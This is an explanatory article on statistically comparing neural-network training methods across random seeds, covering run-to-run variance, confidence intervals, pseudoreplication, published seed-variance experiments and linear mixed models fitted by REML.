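# Comparing training methods across random seeds with linear mixed models, REML and confidence intervals

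## Training methods, random seeds and the question a comparison answers

A training method is a procedure that turns data into a neural network. It may be an optimiser, a loss function, a learning-rate schedule, or a recipe that combines these. To compare two methods, researchers train networks with each and score them on examples that the networks have not seen. Every training run involves chance, so a method's score varies somewhat between repetitions, and a gap between two methods may be luck. The linear mixed model is one statistical tool for this situation, a form of regression that estimates the average difference between methods and, in the same calculation, how much scores vary between repetitions and between network architectures.

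Suppose a team trains an image classifier five times with method A and five times with method B, then tests all ten networks on the same 10,000 images. Each complete training is called a run and starts from its own random seed. The five runs score 90, 87, 93, 89 and 91 per cent with method A, and 88, 91, 85, 89 and 87 per cent with method B. The means, 90 and 88, are two points apart, but the best and worst results of each method are six points apart, and the best network from B beats three of the five from A. These scores are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and they vary more than those of a well-tuned image classifier normally would.

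### What a seed fixes and what it leaves loose

A computer produces its random numbers from a formula. The seed is the number that starts the formula, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Training code uses that sequence in several places. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the network's starting weights (its initialisation), the order of the training examples, the random crops and flips that vary the images, and techniques such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Matching the seeds across methods does not make the runs identical, however. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, repeated their seven main training configurations with the same four seeds, and pointed out that the images and the path of the optimisation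 still differed.

Even two runs with the same seed, code and data can end differently. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units, and the order in which it adds their partial results can change from run to run. Because a computer rounds after each addition, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), so the order can change the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, names this as the typical cause of nondeterminism in training and describes deterministic code, which forces a fixed order. *DASH* (2026), a paper on making such code fast, measured the effect by repeating one backward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change, ten times. The results differed by about 0.0001 with ordinary code and were identical with deterministic code.

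Software is another source of variation. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, states that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. It adds that cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, may time several algorithms to find the fastest and choose a different one on the next run. Researchers cannot control this kind of noise with a seed, only switch it on or off. Deterministic settings remove much of it on one machine with one software version, but they usually reduce speed, by around 15% for cuDNN according to Summers and Dinneen.

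Training can amplify even differences this small. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image network twice with every source of chance held fixed, but changed the last binary digit of one weight in one copy. After three passes through the data, one copy reached 41% accuracy and the other 31%. The two finished much closer together, at 90.0% and 90.1%, but across 100 runs the unseeded noise in cuDNN alone made final accuracy vary nearly as much as all sources of chance combined. A fixed seed is therefore mostly useful for debugging, because reproducing seed 0 bit for bit repeats the same draw, and a comparison of methods needs new ones.

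### Reading the ten runs

The mean of method A's five scores is 90. The standard deviation measures how far single runs lie from that mean. The deviations are 0, −3, 3, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 20. Dividing 20 by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 5, and the standard deviation is the square root of 5, about 2.24 points.

The standard error measures how much the mean of five runs would typically vary if the team repeated the set of five with new seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 2.24/√5, or 1.0 point. Training more runs would shrink the standard error, to about 0.5 points with twenty runs, but the standard deviation would stay roughly the same because individual runs would still vary as much. Method B has the same standard deviation, so its standard error is also 1.0 point. For a difference between two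 independent means, the squared standard errors add, so the two-point gap has a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.41 points.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. For the gap between A and B, the interval is two points plus or minus 2.31 standard errors, or −1.3 to 5.3 points. The multiplier would be 1.96 if the team knew the true standard deviation, but they have only an estimate from ten runs. Estimating two means from the same runs leaves eight degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information behind the variance estimate, and Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom gives the larger multiplier. People often miss that the 95% describes the procedure and not any single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence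 intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

A t-test divides the observed gap by its standard error, here 2/1.41 = 1.41, and compares the ratio with the same t distribution to get a p-value. The American Statistical Association defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed (quoted in Etz, *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*). The model here assumes that both methods have the same true mean and that runs scatter around it independently, in roughly a bell curve. The p-value is 0.20, so if A and B were equally good, about one in five experiments of this size would still show a gap of two points or more in either direction. Researchers customarily call a difference significant when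 p is below 0.05.

This does not mean that the methods have a 20% chance of being equal, or that A has an 80% chance of being better. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) relays the Association's 2016 statement that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data. It also does not measure the size or importance of an effect, which is another of the principles that Nuzzo (2020) sets out. With 500 runs per method and the same spread, a gap of 0.3 points would give p = 0.03, but most users would not care about a gap that small.

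A large p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal either. The interval from −1.3 to 5.3 includes a five-point advantage, and a team that wants to claim equality has to decide in advance how small a difference it will treat as negligible. A small p-value can also occur when there is no difference. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two copies of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, with five seeds each, and the t-test gave p = 0.031. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty comparisons between identical methods will produce a p-value below the threshold, even when every assumption of the test holds.

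### Three questions and their units of replication

All these formulas use the number of observations, and they still give a result if a team enters the wrong number. The right number depends on what the team wants to know. Someone shipping a product may need to choose between two particular trained networks. A researcher proposing a method wants to know which method gives the better network on average, over new runs with the same architecture and data. A reader who plans to use the method on an architecture nobody has tried also needs an average over new architectures.

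*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses two products to show how choosing a network differs from choosing a method. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the instrument, so the quality of that classifier is what matters. The maker of an e-mail program that learns what each user considers junk mail ships the learning algorithm itself, which trains a new classifier on each user's messages.

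Each of these questions has its own unit of replication, which is what researchers must sample again, independently, to gain one more piece of evidence. In a choice between two trained networks, the unit is the test image. The team can count the correct answers on the 10,000 test images exactly, so uncertainty arises only when the claim extends to new images of the same kind. For that claim, the 10,000 images count as 10,000 observations. If a network is right on 90% of them, its estimated accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points.

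Comparing training methods requires several runs of each. Take A's worst network, which scores 87%, and B's best, which scores 91%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference, calculated over images, is about 0.44 points, so B's network leads by about nine standard errors. This shows that B's network is better than A's, but not that B is the better method, and A has the higher mean score. Dietterich noted that McNemar's test, a standard test that compares two classifiers on the examples that only one of them gets wrong, likewise does not directly measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in the learning algorithm.

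Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often this confusion produces a false finding. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 networks with the same method, changing only the seed, and split them into two equal groups as if they came from two methods. They then compared single networks from the two groups with a significance test over the test set. A valid test of the methods would find a difference in at most 5% of pairs, but this one found a difference in 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs, depending on the task. Choosing the best of fifty runs on each side by its score on separate development data, which is common practice, lowered the range only to between 9.4% and 29.1%. Reimers and Gurevych attributed the false findings to inferring a better method from a better network,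 and not to the test itself, which is valid for comparing two networks.

Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a simulated communications network that delivers a million packets in one run. The experimenter has one experimental unit, observed a million times. Krishnamachari's default remedy is to reduce each run to one number and analyze those numbers, as in the calculation with ten accuracies.

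A larger test set is no substitute for more runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a score into a part from the run and a part from the test items, and only the second part shrinks as the test set grows. In the example, the variance between runs is 5. If each run were tested on a fresh sample of 10,000 images, the choice of images would account for about 0.09 of that 5, so an unlimited supply of images would lower the standard deviation only from 2.24 to 2.22.

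Less obvious forms of pseudoreplication arise within a run. Researchers often save a network at several points during training, and these checkpoints share a seed and a training history. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore uses the run as its unit and treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), whose method has an additional random component, uses three draws of that component per seed in its first set of experiments and averages over them before counting replicates.

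If the team repeats its experiment on four architectures, with fifty runs in each cell (one combination of architecture and method), it will have 400 runs. These estimate the gap between A and B on each of the four architectures very precisely, but they provide only four observations for predicting the gap on a fifth. Anand (2026) states a similar limit explicitly in *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*. The study compared ways of searching for a compressed version of a language model over ten seeds. Its intervals describe chance in the search for one model and fixed texts, and it makes no claim about other models.

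The data limit a comparison's conclusions in the same way. Behbahani and colleagues had 31 test photographs and state that their intervals over four seeds do not cover new photographs or a different split of the data. Knopov and Shvai note that if a method happens to suit one test set, no number of runs scored on that set will reveal it. The broadest version of the question is which algorithm will do better on new domains, and Dietterich thought this was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning.

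### Fixed and random effects

A mixed model includes both fixed and random effects, and the research question determines which effects are which. An effect is fixed when researchers want its value for the particular levels they studied. Method is a fixed effect here because the team chose A and B specifically and wants the difference between them. An effect is random when its levels represent a larger population. Each level's deviation is then treated as one draw, and the quantity of interest is how much the draws vary. In radiology, as Knopov and Shvai recount, studies of diagnostic accuracy have long treated both readers and cases as random, which suits claims about doctors and patients outside the study. Architectures can also be treated as random. A random intercept captures the possibility that one architecture scores higher than another under both methods. The gap between A and B may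 also differ across architectures, which requires a second random effect, the method-by-architecture effect. Suppose the gaps on four architectures are 3, 1, 4 and 0 points. The mean gap is 2 points whether architecture is fixed or random, but the uncertainty differs. If architecture is fixed, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs, and fifty runs per cell make it small. Treating architecture as random adds uncertainty from the spread of the four gaps, because a fifth architecture would have its own gap.

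## Experiments that repeat the same training many times

The standard deviation of 2.24 points in the example came from invented scores. To measure a real one, researchers keep the method, architecture and data fixed, change only the seed, and train again, sometimes tens of thousands of times.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each run took about 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard then trained 500 seeds for twice as long to see whether the differences would shrink. The mean rose to 90.70%, but the standard deviation was still 0.20 points, and the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy had levelled off. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Picard had enough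 computing time for 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.37 to 0.46 points apart. Accuracy would probably vary more with training from scratch, because all 50 runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer initialised at random.

Picard remarked that a gap of 1.82 points, the difference between the best and worst of the 10,000 seeds, would be enough to get a method published. The size of that gap depends heavily on the number of seeds. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, fifty span 4.5, and 10,000 span about 7.7. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, 10,000 seeds should therefore span about 1.77 points, which is roughly the gap Picard found, so there is no need to suppose that any seed is special. A range means little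 without the number of runs, whereas a standard deviation stays about the same however many runs there are. Picard worried that researchers search through seeds without meaning to, since someone who tries fifty small variations of a method and keeps the best has also tried fifty seeds.

Accuracy across repeated training runs can be far from normally distributed. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, 16 times with identical settings. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Four runs learned almost nothing, scoring between 8.6% and 19.7%, where guessing gives about 10%. Twelve runs near 99% and four near 12% would give almost exactly that standard deviation, with no run near the mean. Pham and colleagues attributed the failures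 to the random initial weights, and no runs failed when they fixed the seeds. Such failures need separate treatment in an analysis, because a t-test or a mixed model summarises runs by their mean and spread.

The larger networks in the same study varied less. Over 16 runs, the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, trained to sort photographs into 100 classes, had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and a range of 2.8 points. With the seeds fixed, the range was still 2.9 points, all from software noise that the seeds do not control, which agrees with what Summers and Dinneen found. These figures are on the high side for two reasons. Pham and colleagues repeated each set of 16 runs under eleven combinations of software versions and reported the most variable set. They also tested on 2,500 images, a quarter of the usual number, and the size of the test set greatly affects the measured variation.

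### Lucky seeds and a finite test set

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but a stable spread in accuracy doesn't show this. The same spread would appear if every network were equally good and they differed only by luck on the particular test images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tried to distinguish these two explanations by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of four lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 1.87 points without training to 0.56, 0.19 and 0.15 points as training got longer. Even at 64 passes, the most and least accurate runs were 1.4 points apart.

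Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. If some seeds produce better networks, runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after short training, but after 64 passes the relation had almost vanished. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

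The next step extends this from halves to single images. Across many runs, each image has an error rate, the share of networks that get it wrong. Call it εᵢ for image i. An image with an error rate of 0.4 then acts like a biased coin that each new run tosses afresh. Suppose that the tosses for different images are independent, so that a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on another. The variance of the test score between runs is then

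(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images and the sum runs over all of them. Images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to the sum, and all of the variation comes from the doubtful ones in between.

Jordan checked the independence assumption on pairs of test images. For one pair, 36.2% of the networks classified the first image correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Jordan also checked the full formula, which gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with an observed value of 0.149.

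The small excess measures how much the networks really differ. Subtracting the variances, 0.149² − 0.145², and taking the square root gives about 0.03 points, close to Jordan's own estimate of 0.033. This is the standard deviation that would remain if the team could test each network on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimate for ImageNet was almost the same, at 0.034 points, although the 1,000 runs had a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the test set.

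Jordan also explained why the noise is unavoidable. Networks trained with different seeds tend to be calibrated as a group: among the images that 30 to 40% of them label "cat", about 30 to 40% really are cats. Jordan proved that, for two-class problems, this calibration makes the variance between runs about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images, plus the variance from any real differences between the networks. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, even when all the networks are equally good. The formula fitted closely across 511 two-class problems that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

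Picard did not split the test images, but the same mechanism would explain most of the spread in that experiment. If the coin-toss variance grows in proportion to the error rate, Picard's longer runs, which had a 9.3% error rate, should have a standard deviation of about 0.19 points on the usual 10,000 images, close to the 0.20 that Picard measured.

Retraining a network and keeping the best scorer therefore gains almost nothing on new images. The noise still matters when comparing methods, because it moves the scores whether or not the networks differ in true accuracy. A larger test set reduces this noise for Jordan's fully trained networks, where four times as many images would cut the standard deviation from 0.149 to about 0.08 points. More images barely helped in the invented example, where the variance between runs was 5.

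### Runs that differ in substance

Jordan found several limits to this account. After only four passes through the data, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.52 points for real differences between networks. When a finished language model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task, the real differences can be small or large. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the model BERT 1,000 times each on a small task that compares sentences. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but the real differences between networks had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, the two values were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real, and training it several times and keeping the best network does help.

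Networks that perform almost equally well on one kind of data can differ more on another. The 1,000 ImageNet networks differed by an estimated 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. They had not been taught about sketches, and training with different seeds seems to have led them to handle sketches differently. Jordan found larger differences on all three test sets that were clearly unlike the training data, and could not explain why.

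Researchers also compare scores other than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no small change to the input will alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to certify 100 inputs for each. At one size of permitted change, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points.

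Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split with 50 inputs in each half and got the opposite result. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network that was easy to certify on one half was easy to certify on the other. The spread was also too large to be explained by chance. With 100 inputs and a mean near 54%, independent coin tosses would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far below the observed 28.9 points. The seeds therefore produced networks that really differ, at least in how readily the program can certify them within its five-minute limit per input.

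Le and Cao stopped each training run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, which pushes the accuracies together by design and so qualifies the contrast with accuracy. The results were also less clear on their second dataset, images of frost on Mars, where standard deviations ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points and correlations between the halves from 0.31 to 0.83. They took the weaker correlations as a sign that a lucky seed may not do well on new data. But with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and with only 50 inputs in each half, coin-toss noise would lower the correlation anyway.

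Fairness measures can behave in the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The word error rate (roughly, the share of words the model gets wrong) varied by only 0.04 points between seeds on held-out recordings of the kind used for training. It varied by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and the seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally the model served different groups of speakers, by dividing the gap in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups by the overall error rate.

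They compared the seed's influence with that of audio compression, a design setting that determines how much detail the model receives from the speech. They trained one model for every combination of three seeds and three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the gaps by age (90.8%) and gender (87.5%). The seed's influence shrank when they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied. The percentages are rough because they ran each of the nine combinations only once, so the design cannot separate ordinary noise from changes in the seed's effect across compression levels.

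Ginjala and colleagues also checked directly whether their test set was too small. They enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The interval that reflects the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. More test data would not have removed this variation, because the trained networks themselves differed.

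Fine-tuning with little data gives some of the largest differences between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. They then repeated one recipe with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had inferred from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the required final line, compared with 3% and 10% in the others, so much of the drop may be due to the form of the answers. Three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a wide 95% interval, from 2.3 to 27.7. Other properties hardly changed between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, at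 a typical length of 132 to 152 words.

Some differences between pretrained models also appear only after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final training losses were all within a 5% band, but after identical fine-tuning on a new task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variation, which repeated fine-tuning of a single pretrained model would not have shown.

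### Initialisation and data order

Some experiments use separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, then hold one fixed and vary the other. Jordan did this with 4,000 CIFAR-10 runs per condition. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) did it with an image generator, which they scored by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports such an experiment on a language model with 300 million parameters, scored by its loss, with five runs per condition. The table gives the standard deviation between runs in each case.

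| Study and score | Everything varies | Only initialisation varies | Only data order varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, accuracy in points | 0.160 | 0.158 | about the same |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.221 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, loss | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 |

Varying any one source of randomness gives Jordan's networks almost the whole standard deviation of 0.16 points. If three equal sources added up independently, each would give only about 0.09. The difference arises because training is sensitive to very small changes, as Summers and Dinneen described. When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 passes, the changed network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images. Two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Once two runs diverge, it makes little difference what caused it. Runs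 have less time to diverge in short training, and after four passes varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied.

The image generators lie between these cases. Their training adds fresh random noise to the images at every step, and this noise was the largest source of variation, with a standard deviation of 0.336. Adding the variances of the three sources would give a total standard deviation of 0.50, more than the 0.438 that Dufour and colleagues observed with 25 training seeds, so the sources overlap here as well. Repeating training with the same seed gave a standard deviation of only 0.047, from hardware noise. Generating new images from a fixed network gave 0.137. Researchers usually base error bars for these models on such redrawn images, so the error bars leave out most of the variation. Larger models and longer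 training did little to narrow the spread relative to the mean.

It is easy to read too much into small experiments on this question. In the blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained a 163-million-parameter language model three times per condition. The losses had a standard deviation of 0.0085 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0061 when only the randomness during training varied. (Thomas printed 0.0121 and 0.0087 because the calculation did not divide the sum of squared deviations by two, the number of runs minus one.) Thomas concluded that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, and thought the small number of runs was very unlikely to explain the difference. But if the two sources were equally strong, two independent sets of three runs would give standard deviations at least this far apart about two times in three.

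Yang and Park crossed ten initialisations with ten data orders and trained all 100 combinations. Initialisations from high-scoring seeds did not tend to score well with other data orders. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialisation with the other orders was −0.12, and the correlation for its data order with other initialisations was 0.02. The two best new combinations each outscored both of the seeds they came from. For these models, a good result depends on the combination of initialisation and data order, so there is no useful way to say what share of it is due to initialisation.

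*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initialisation and data order affected accuracy outside the training distribution about equally, but did not affect accuracy within it. In the speech experiment, every run began from the same weights, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap was still 78% of its original value, so data order was probably the main source of variation, although Ginjala and colleagues did not rule out hardware noise.

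### What repeated training can settle

Repeating one method many times shows the size and shape of the noise, which is useful to know before comparing methods. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.149 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so a 0.2-point lead between single runs of two methods could easily be noise. The LeNet5 runs show that a mean can hide two separate groups. But repeating only one method can't measure the difference between methods, however many seeds are used.

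Using a variance estimate from someone else's experiment is also risky, because the variance between runs depends on the training method. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 training in two separate ways, by removing 80% of the training images and by removing the random crops and flips. Each change lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, but removing the crops and flips produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing the images. Le and Cao compared their standard deviation of 28.9 points with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, which were all below 10 points and reported without confidence intervals. Their criticism of the missing intervals is fair, but they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and methods designed to make networks robust may well vary less from seed to seed.

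A comparison needs repeated runs of both methods. Pham and colleagues imagined a researcher who proposes ResNet38 as an improvement on ResNet56. Over 16 runs each, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 90.3%, but comparing one unlucky ResNet56 run with one lucky ResNet38 run would have put ResNet38 ahead by a full percentage point. In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to test real proposals for speech recognition in Garhwali, a Himalayan language with little recorded data. Over five seeds, neither of two alternative loss functions beat the standard one, while varying the speed of the recordings gave a small gain that held up in most cases. Such a comparison still leaves out the variation between architectures.

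## The linear mixed model and how REML fits it

A team that compares training methods on several architectures can analyse all the runs together with a linear mixed model, rather than run a separate t-test for each architecture. The model represents each score as a sum of effects with different causes. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the usual way to estimate how much each effect varies.

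### Building the model one term at a time

The simplest model has an average, a difference between the methods and a residual:

y = μ + δx + e

Here y is the score of one run and μ is the average over both methods. Because x is +½ for method A and −½ for method B, δ is method A's mean score minus method B's. The residual e covers everything that makes runs of the same method differ. For the ten runs in the opening example, the estimate of δ is 2 points, and testing whether δ is zero gives the same result as the t-test.

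With several architectures, the model also needs the random intercept a. Each architecture has one value of a, which we assume is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Since a shifts both methods equally, it cancels out of the difference between them.

When the model includes the method-by-architecture effect g, the gap on any one architecture is δ + g. In the earlier example with gaps of 3, 1, 4 and 0 points, the estimate of δ is 2, and the gaps deviate from it by 1, −1, 2 and −2 points. Part of each deviation is noise from the runs, and the rest is g.

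Finally, some starting weights may lead to better networks than others. The initialisation effect w has one value for each set of starting weights, which gives the full model:

y = μ + (δ + g)x + a + w + e

The fixed effects are μ and δ. The model describes each of the other terms only by its variance, and the variances var(a), var(g), var(w) and var(e) are called the variance components. This keeps the number of unknowns small. The lecture notes *Mixed and Hierarchical Models* give the example of an income survey covering about 3,200 American counties. A model with a random intercept for each county needs only three parameters: the overall mean, the variance between counties and the variance within them.

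Some analysts give each cell its own random draw instead of using g. The gap on an architecture then includes the difference between two draws, so var(g) is twice the cell variance the software reports.

Machine-learning researchers have used several versions of this model. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) concerns methods for tuning training settings. It treats the algorithm as a fixed effect and the benchmark as a random effect, so benchmarks take the place of architectures. *DECoVaC* (2019) nests model, optimiser, training settings, seed and rerun, each inside the one before.

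### Why seed 7 means different things in different networks

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when a team trains every architecture with every method. A factor is nested within another when each of its levels occurs in only one level of the other. Initialisations are nested within architectures, because a set of starting weights fits only the architecture it was made for.

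Reusing seed numbers across architectures makes this easy to overlook. A team that uses seeds 0 to 9 on six architectures has ten seed numbers but sixty initialisations. Seed 7 always starts the same sequence of random numbers, but a convolutional network and a transformer arrange that sequence into weights of different shapes and sizes. They also use different amounts of it before the program shuffles the data. If seed 7 gives better-than-average results with one architecture, there is no reason to expect it to do so with the other.

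The analyst has to tell the software which structure applies. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes the notation of lme4, a widely used R package. The formula `(1 | architecture/seed)` gives each architecture an intercept and each seed within it another. The formula `(1 | architecture) + (1 | seed)` crosses the factors, so seed 7 has a single effect that applies to every architecture. If the seeds are nested, the crossed formula would estimate a shared effect that does not exist and leave most of the real initialisation effect in the residual.

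A seed sometimes controls something that architectures share. If a separate random generator shuffles the data, seed 7 can give every network the same order of examples, and a crossed effect for data order makes sense. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent, one with a memory and one without, to find an object on small grid maps, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each seed fixed the initial weights, the random choice of actions and the order of the training maps. For a given seed, both agents visited the maps in the same order, even though their networks had different weights.

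### The matrix form

Statisticians write the model for all the runs at once as

y = Xb + Zu + e

The column y now holds all n scores, and b holds the p fixed effects, here μ and δ. Each run has a row in X containing a 1 and its value of x. The column u holds the values of a, g and w for every architecture and initialisation, and each row of Z selects the ones that apply to that run. With four architectures and ten initialisations of each, u has 48 entries, but the model describes them with three variances.

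Runs that share a random effect have correlated scores. The matrix V contains the variance of every score and the covariance of every pair. It equals ZGZ′ + R, where G is the covariance matrix of u, R is the covariance matrix of e, and Z′ is Z with its rows and columns swapped. The table shows the entries of V, with an example in which var(a) = 16, var(g) = 4, var(w) = 2 and var(e) = 3.

| Scores | Entry in V | Example |
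|---|---|---|
| One score (its variance) | var(a) + var(g)/4 + var(w) + var(e) | 22 |
| Same architecture and method, different starting weights | var(a) + var(g)/4 | 17 |
| Same architecture, different methods and starting weights | var(a) − var(g)/4 | 15 |
| Same architecture and starting weights, different methods | var(a) − var(g)/4 + var(w) | 17 |
| Different architectures | 0 | 0 |

Two runs from the same cell have a correlation of 17/22, or 0.77, in this example. Treating them as independent would be pseudoreplication.

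If V were known, the best estimate of the fixed effects would come from generalised least squares:

b̂ = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹y

The covariance matrix of this estimate is (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹, and the standard error of δ is the square root of the matching entry on its diagonal. When J architectures have K runs of each method, all from fresh starting weights, the estimate of δ is simply the mean of the J gaps. Its squared standard error is

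[var(g) + 2(var(w) + var(e))/K] / J

Adding runs shrinks only the part that is divided by K.

The matrix formula is more useful when the numbers of runs differ. Suppose one architecture has 50 runs of each method and another has five. With the variances in the example, the variance of the gap is 4 + 2 × 5/50 = 4.2 on the first and 4 + 2 × 5/5 = 6 on the second. Generalised least squares weights each gap by the inverse of its variance, so the first counts 1.4 times as much as the second. If var(g) were zero, it would count ten times as much.

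### What the design can identify

A model can contain a variance that can't be estimated from a particular design, however much data is collected. If every run starts from fresh weights and gives one score, w and e appear only as a sum. Setting var(w) = 2 and var(e) = 3 then gives the same V as setting them to 1 and 4, so the scores can't be used to tell these cases apart. The analyst should leave w out and let the residual cover both. This doesn't affect the comparison of methods, because its standard error depends only on the total variance.

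If both methods start from the same weights, scores that share starting weights have an extra covariance of var(w), as the table shows. The software can then estimate var(w) from how much more alike these pairs are than other pairs on the same architecture. The shared initialisation effect also cancels out of the gap between the methods, so var(w) disappears from the gap's standard error. Any effect that the starting weights have under only one method remains in the residual. This pairing is impossible if the methods initialise the network differently.

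Sharma (2025) shows in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that, with n seeds, pairing lowers the variance of the estimated gap by 2/n times the covariance between the paired scores. Sharma tested this on a simulated economy in which a program learns tax policy with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the 95% interval for the change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, compared with −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent.

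The benefit depends on what the seed controls and how long its influence lasts. In Sharma's simulator, a seed fixes the initial conditions and random events of the whole economy, and seems to determine which of a few tax regimes the program settles into. The benefit may be much smaller for image classifiers. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks varied almost as much with the starting weights held fixed as when everything varied, so two methods given the same starting weights would have little variation in common.

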